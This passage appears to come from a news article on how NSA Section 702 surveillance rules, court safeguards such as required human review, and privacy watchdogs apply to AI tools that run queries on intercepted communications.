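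This would protect privacy better, but the tool would first have to identify which senders were Americans. Under the NSA's procedures, an analyst presumes that a person whose location is unknown is a foreigner unless there is reason to think otherwise. A model might detect clues that an analyst would miss, such as a mention of voting in Ohio. It would also make mistakes, and if it labelled too many foreigners as American, the analyst would have to wait for warrants the law did not require.

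Patel wants Congress to go further and make agencies disclose how they train their models, how well the models perform and how they affect Americans. Agencies would also have to show that the limits on keeping data, revealing names and running queries still work. The renewal that intelligence officials want might contain none of this, which would leave the agencies and a secret court to decide what "query" means.

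### Who checks the NSA

Much of the day-to-day supervision comes from inside the executive branch. Justice Department lawyers review US person queries after the fact, and they worked out what the FBI's filter was doing. But their time is limited. If AI agents ran 1,000 such queries a day and each took 15 minutes to review, the lawyers would need 250 hours a day, or about 31 people working full time.

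The surveillance court depends heavily on what the government reports, though it can appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side. Its 2025 order includes a safeguard that directly affects Imbordino's plan: the NSA requires a human analyst to review Section 702 information before it leaves the agency, and the government must promptly tell the court if it changes that rule or finds that someone broke it. Under the current rule, an AI tool can therefore draft a report on Section 702 material but can't send it outside the agency without human review.

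Staff at PCLOB, the federal privacy watchdog, gave a more reassuring account than the Brennan Center. They found in 2026 that the agencies still followed the targeting rules at a high rate and that the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center made relatively few US person queries. But if the reports about the secret opinion are right, the agencies may have used filters to run queries that those counts leave out. The board has also been weaker since January 2025, when Trump removed its three Democratic members and left it without a quorum.

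In April 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued for records about the NSA's use of AI. Common Dreams quotes two ACLU lawyers, Rather and Toomey, who warned that AI tools could "automate decisions that once relied on human expertise". More than two years later, the public still can't tell whether the NSA counts a language model's search as a query.
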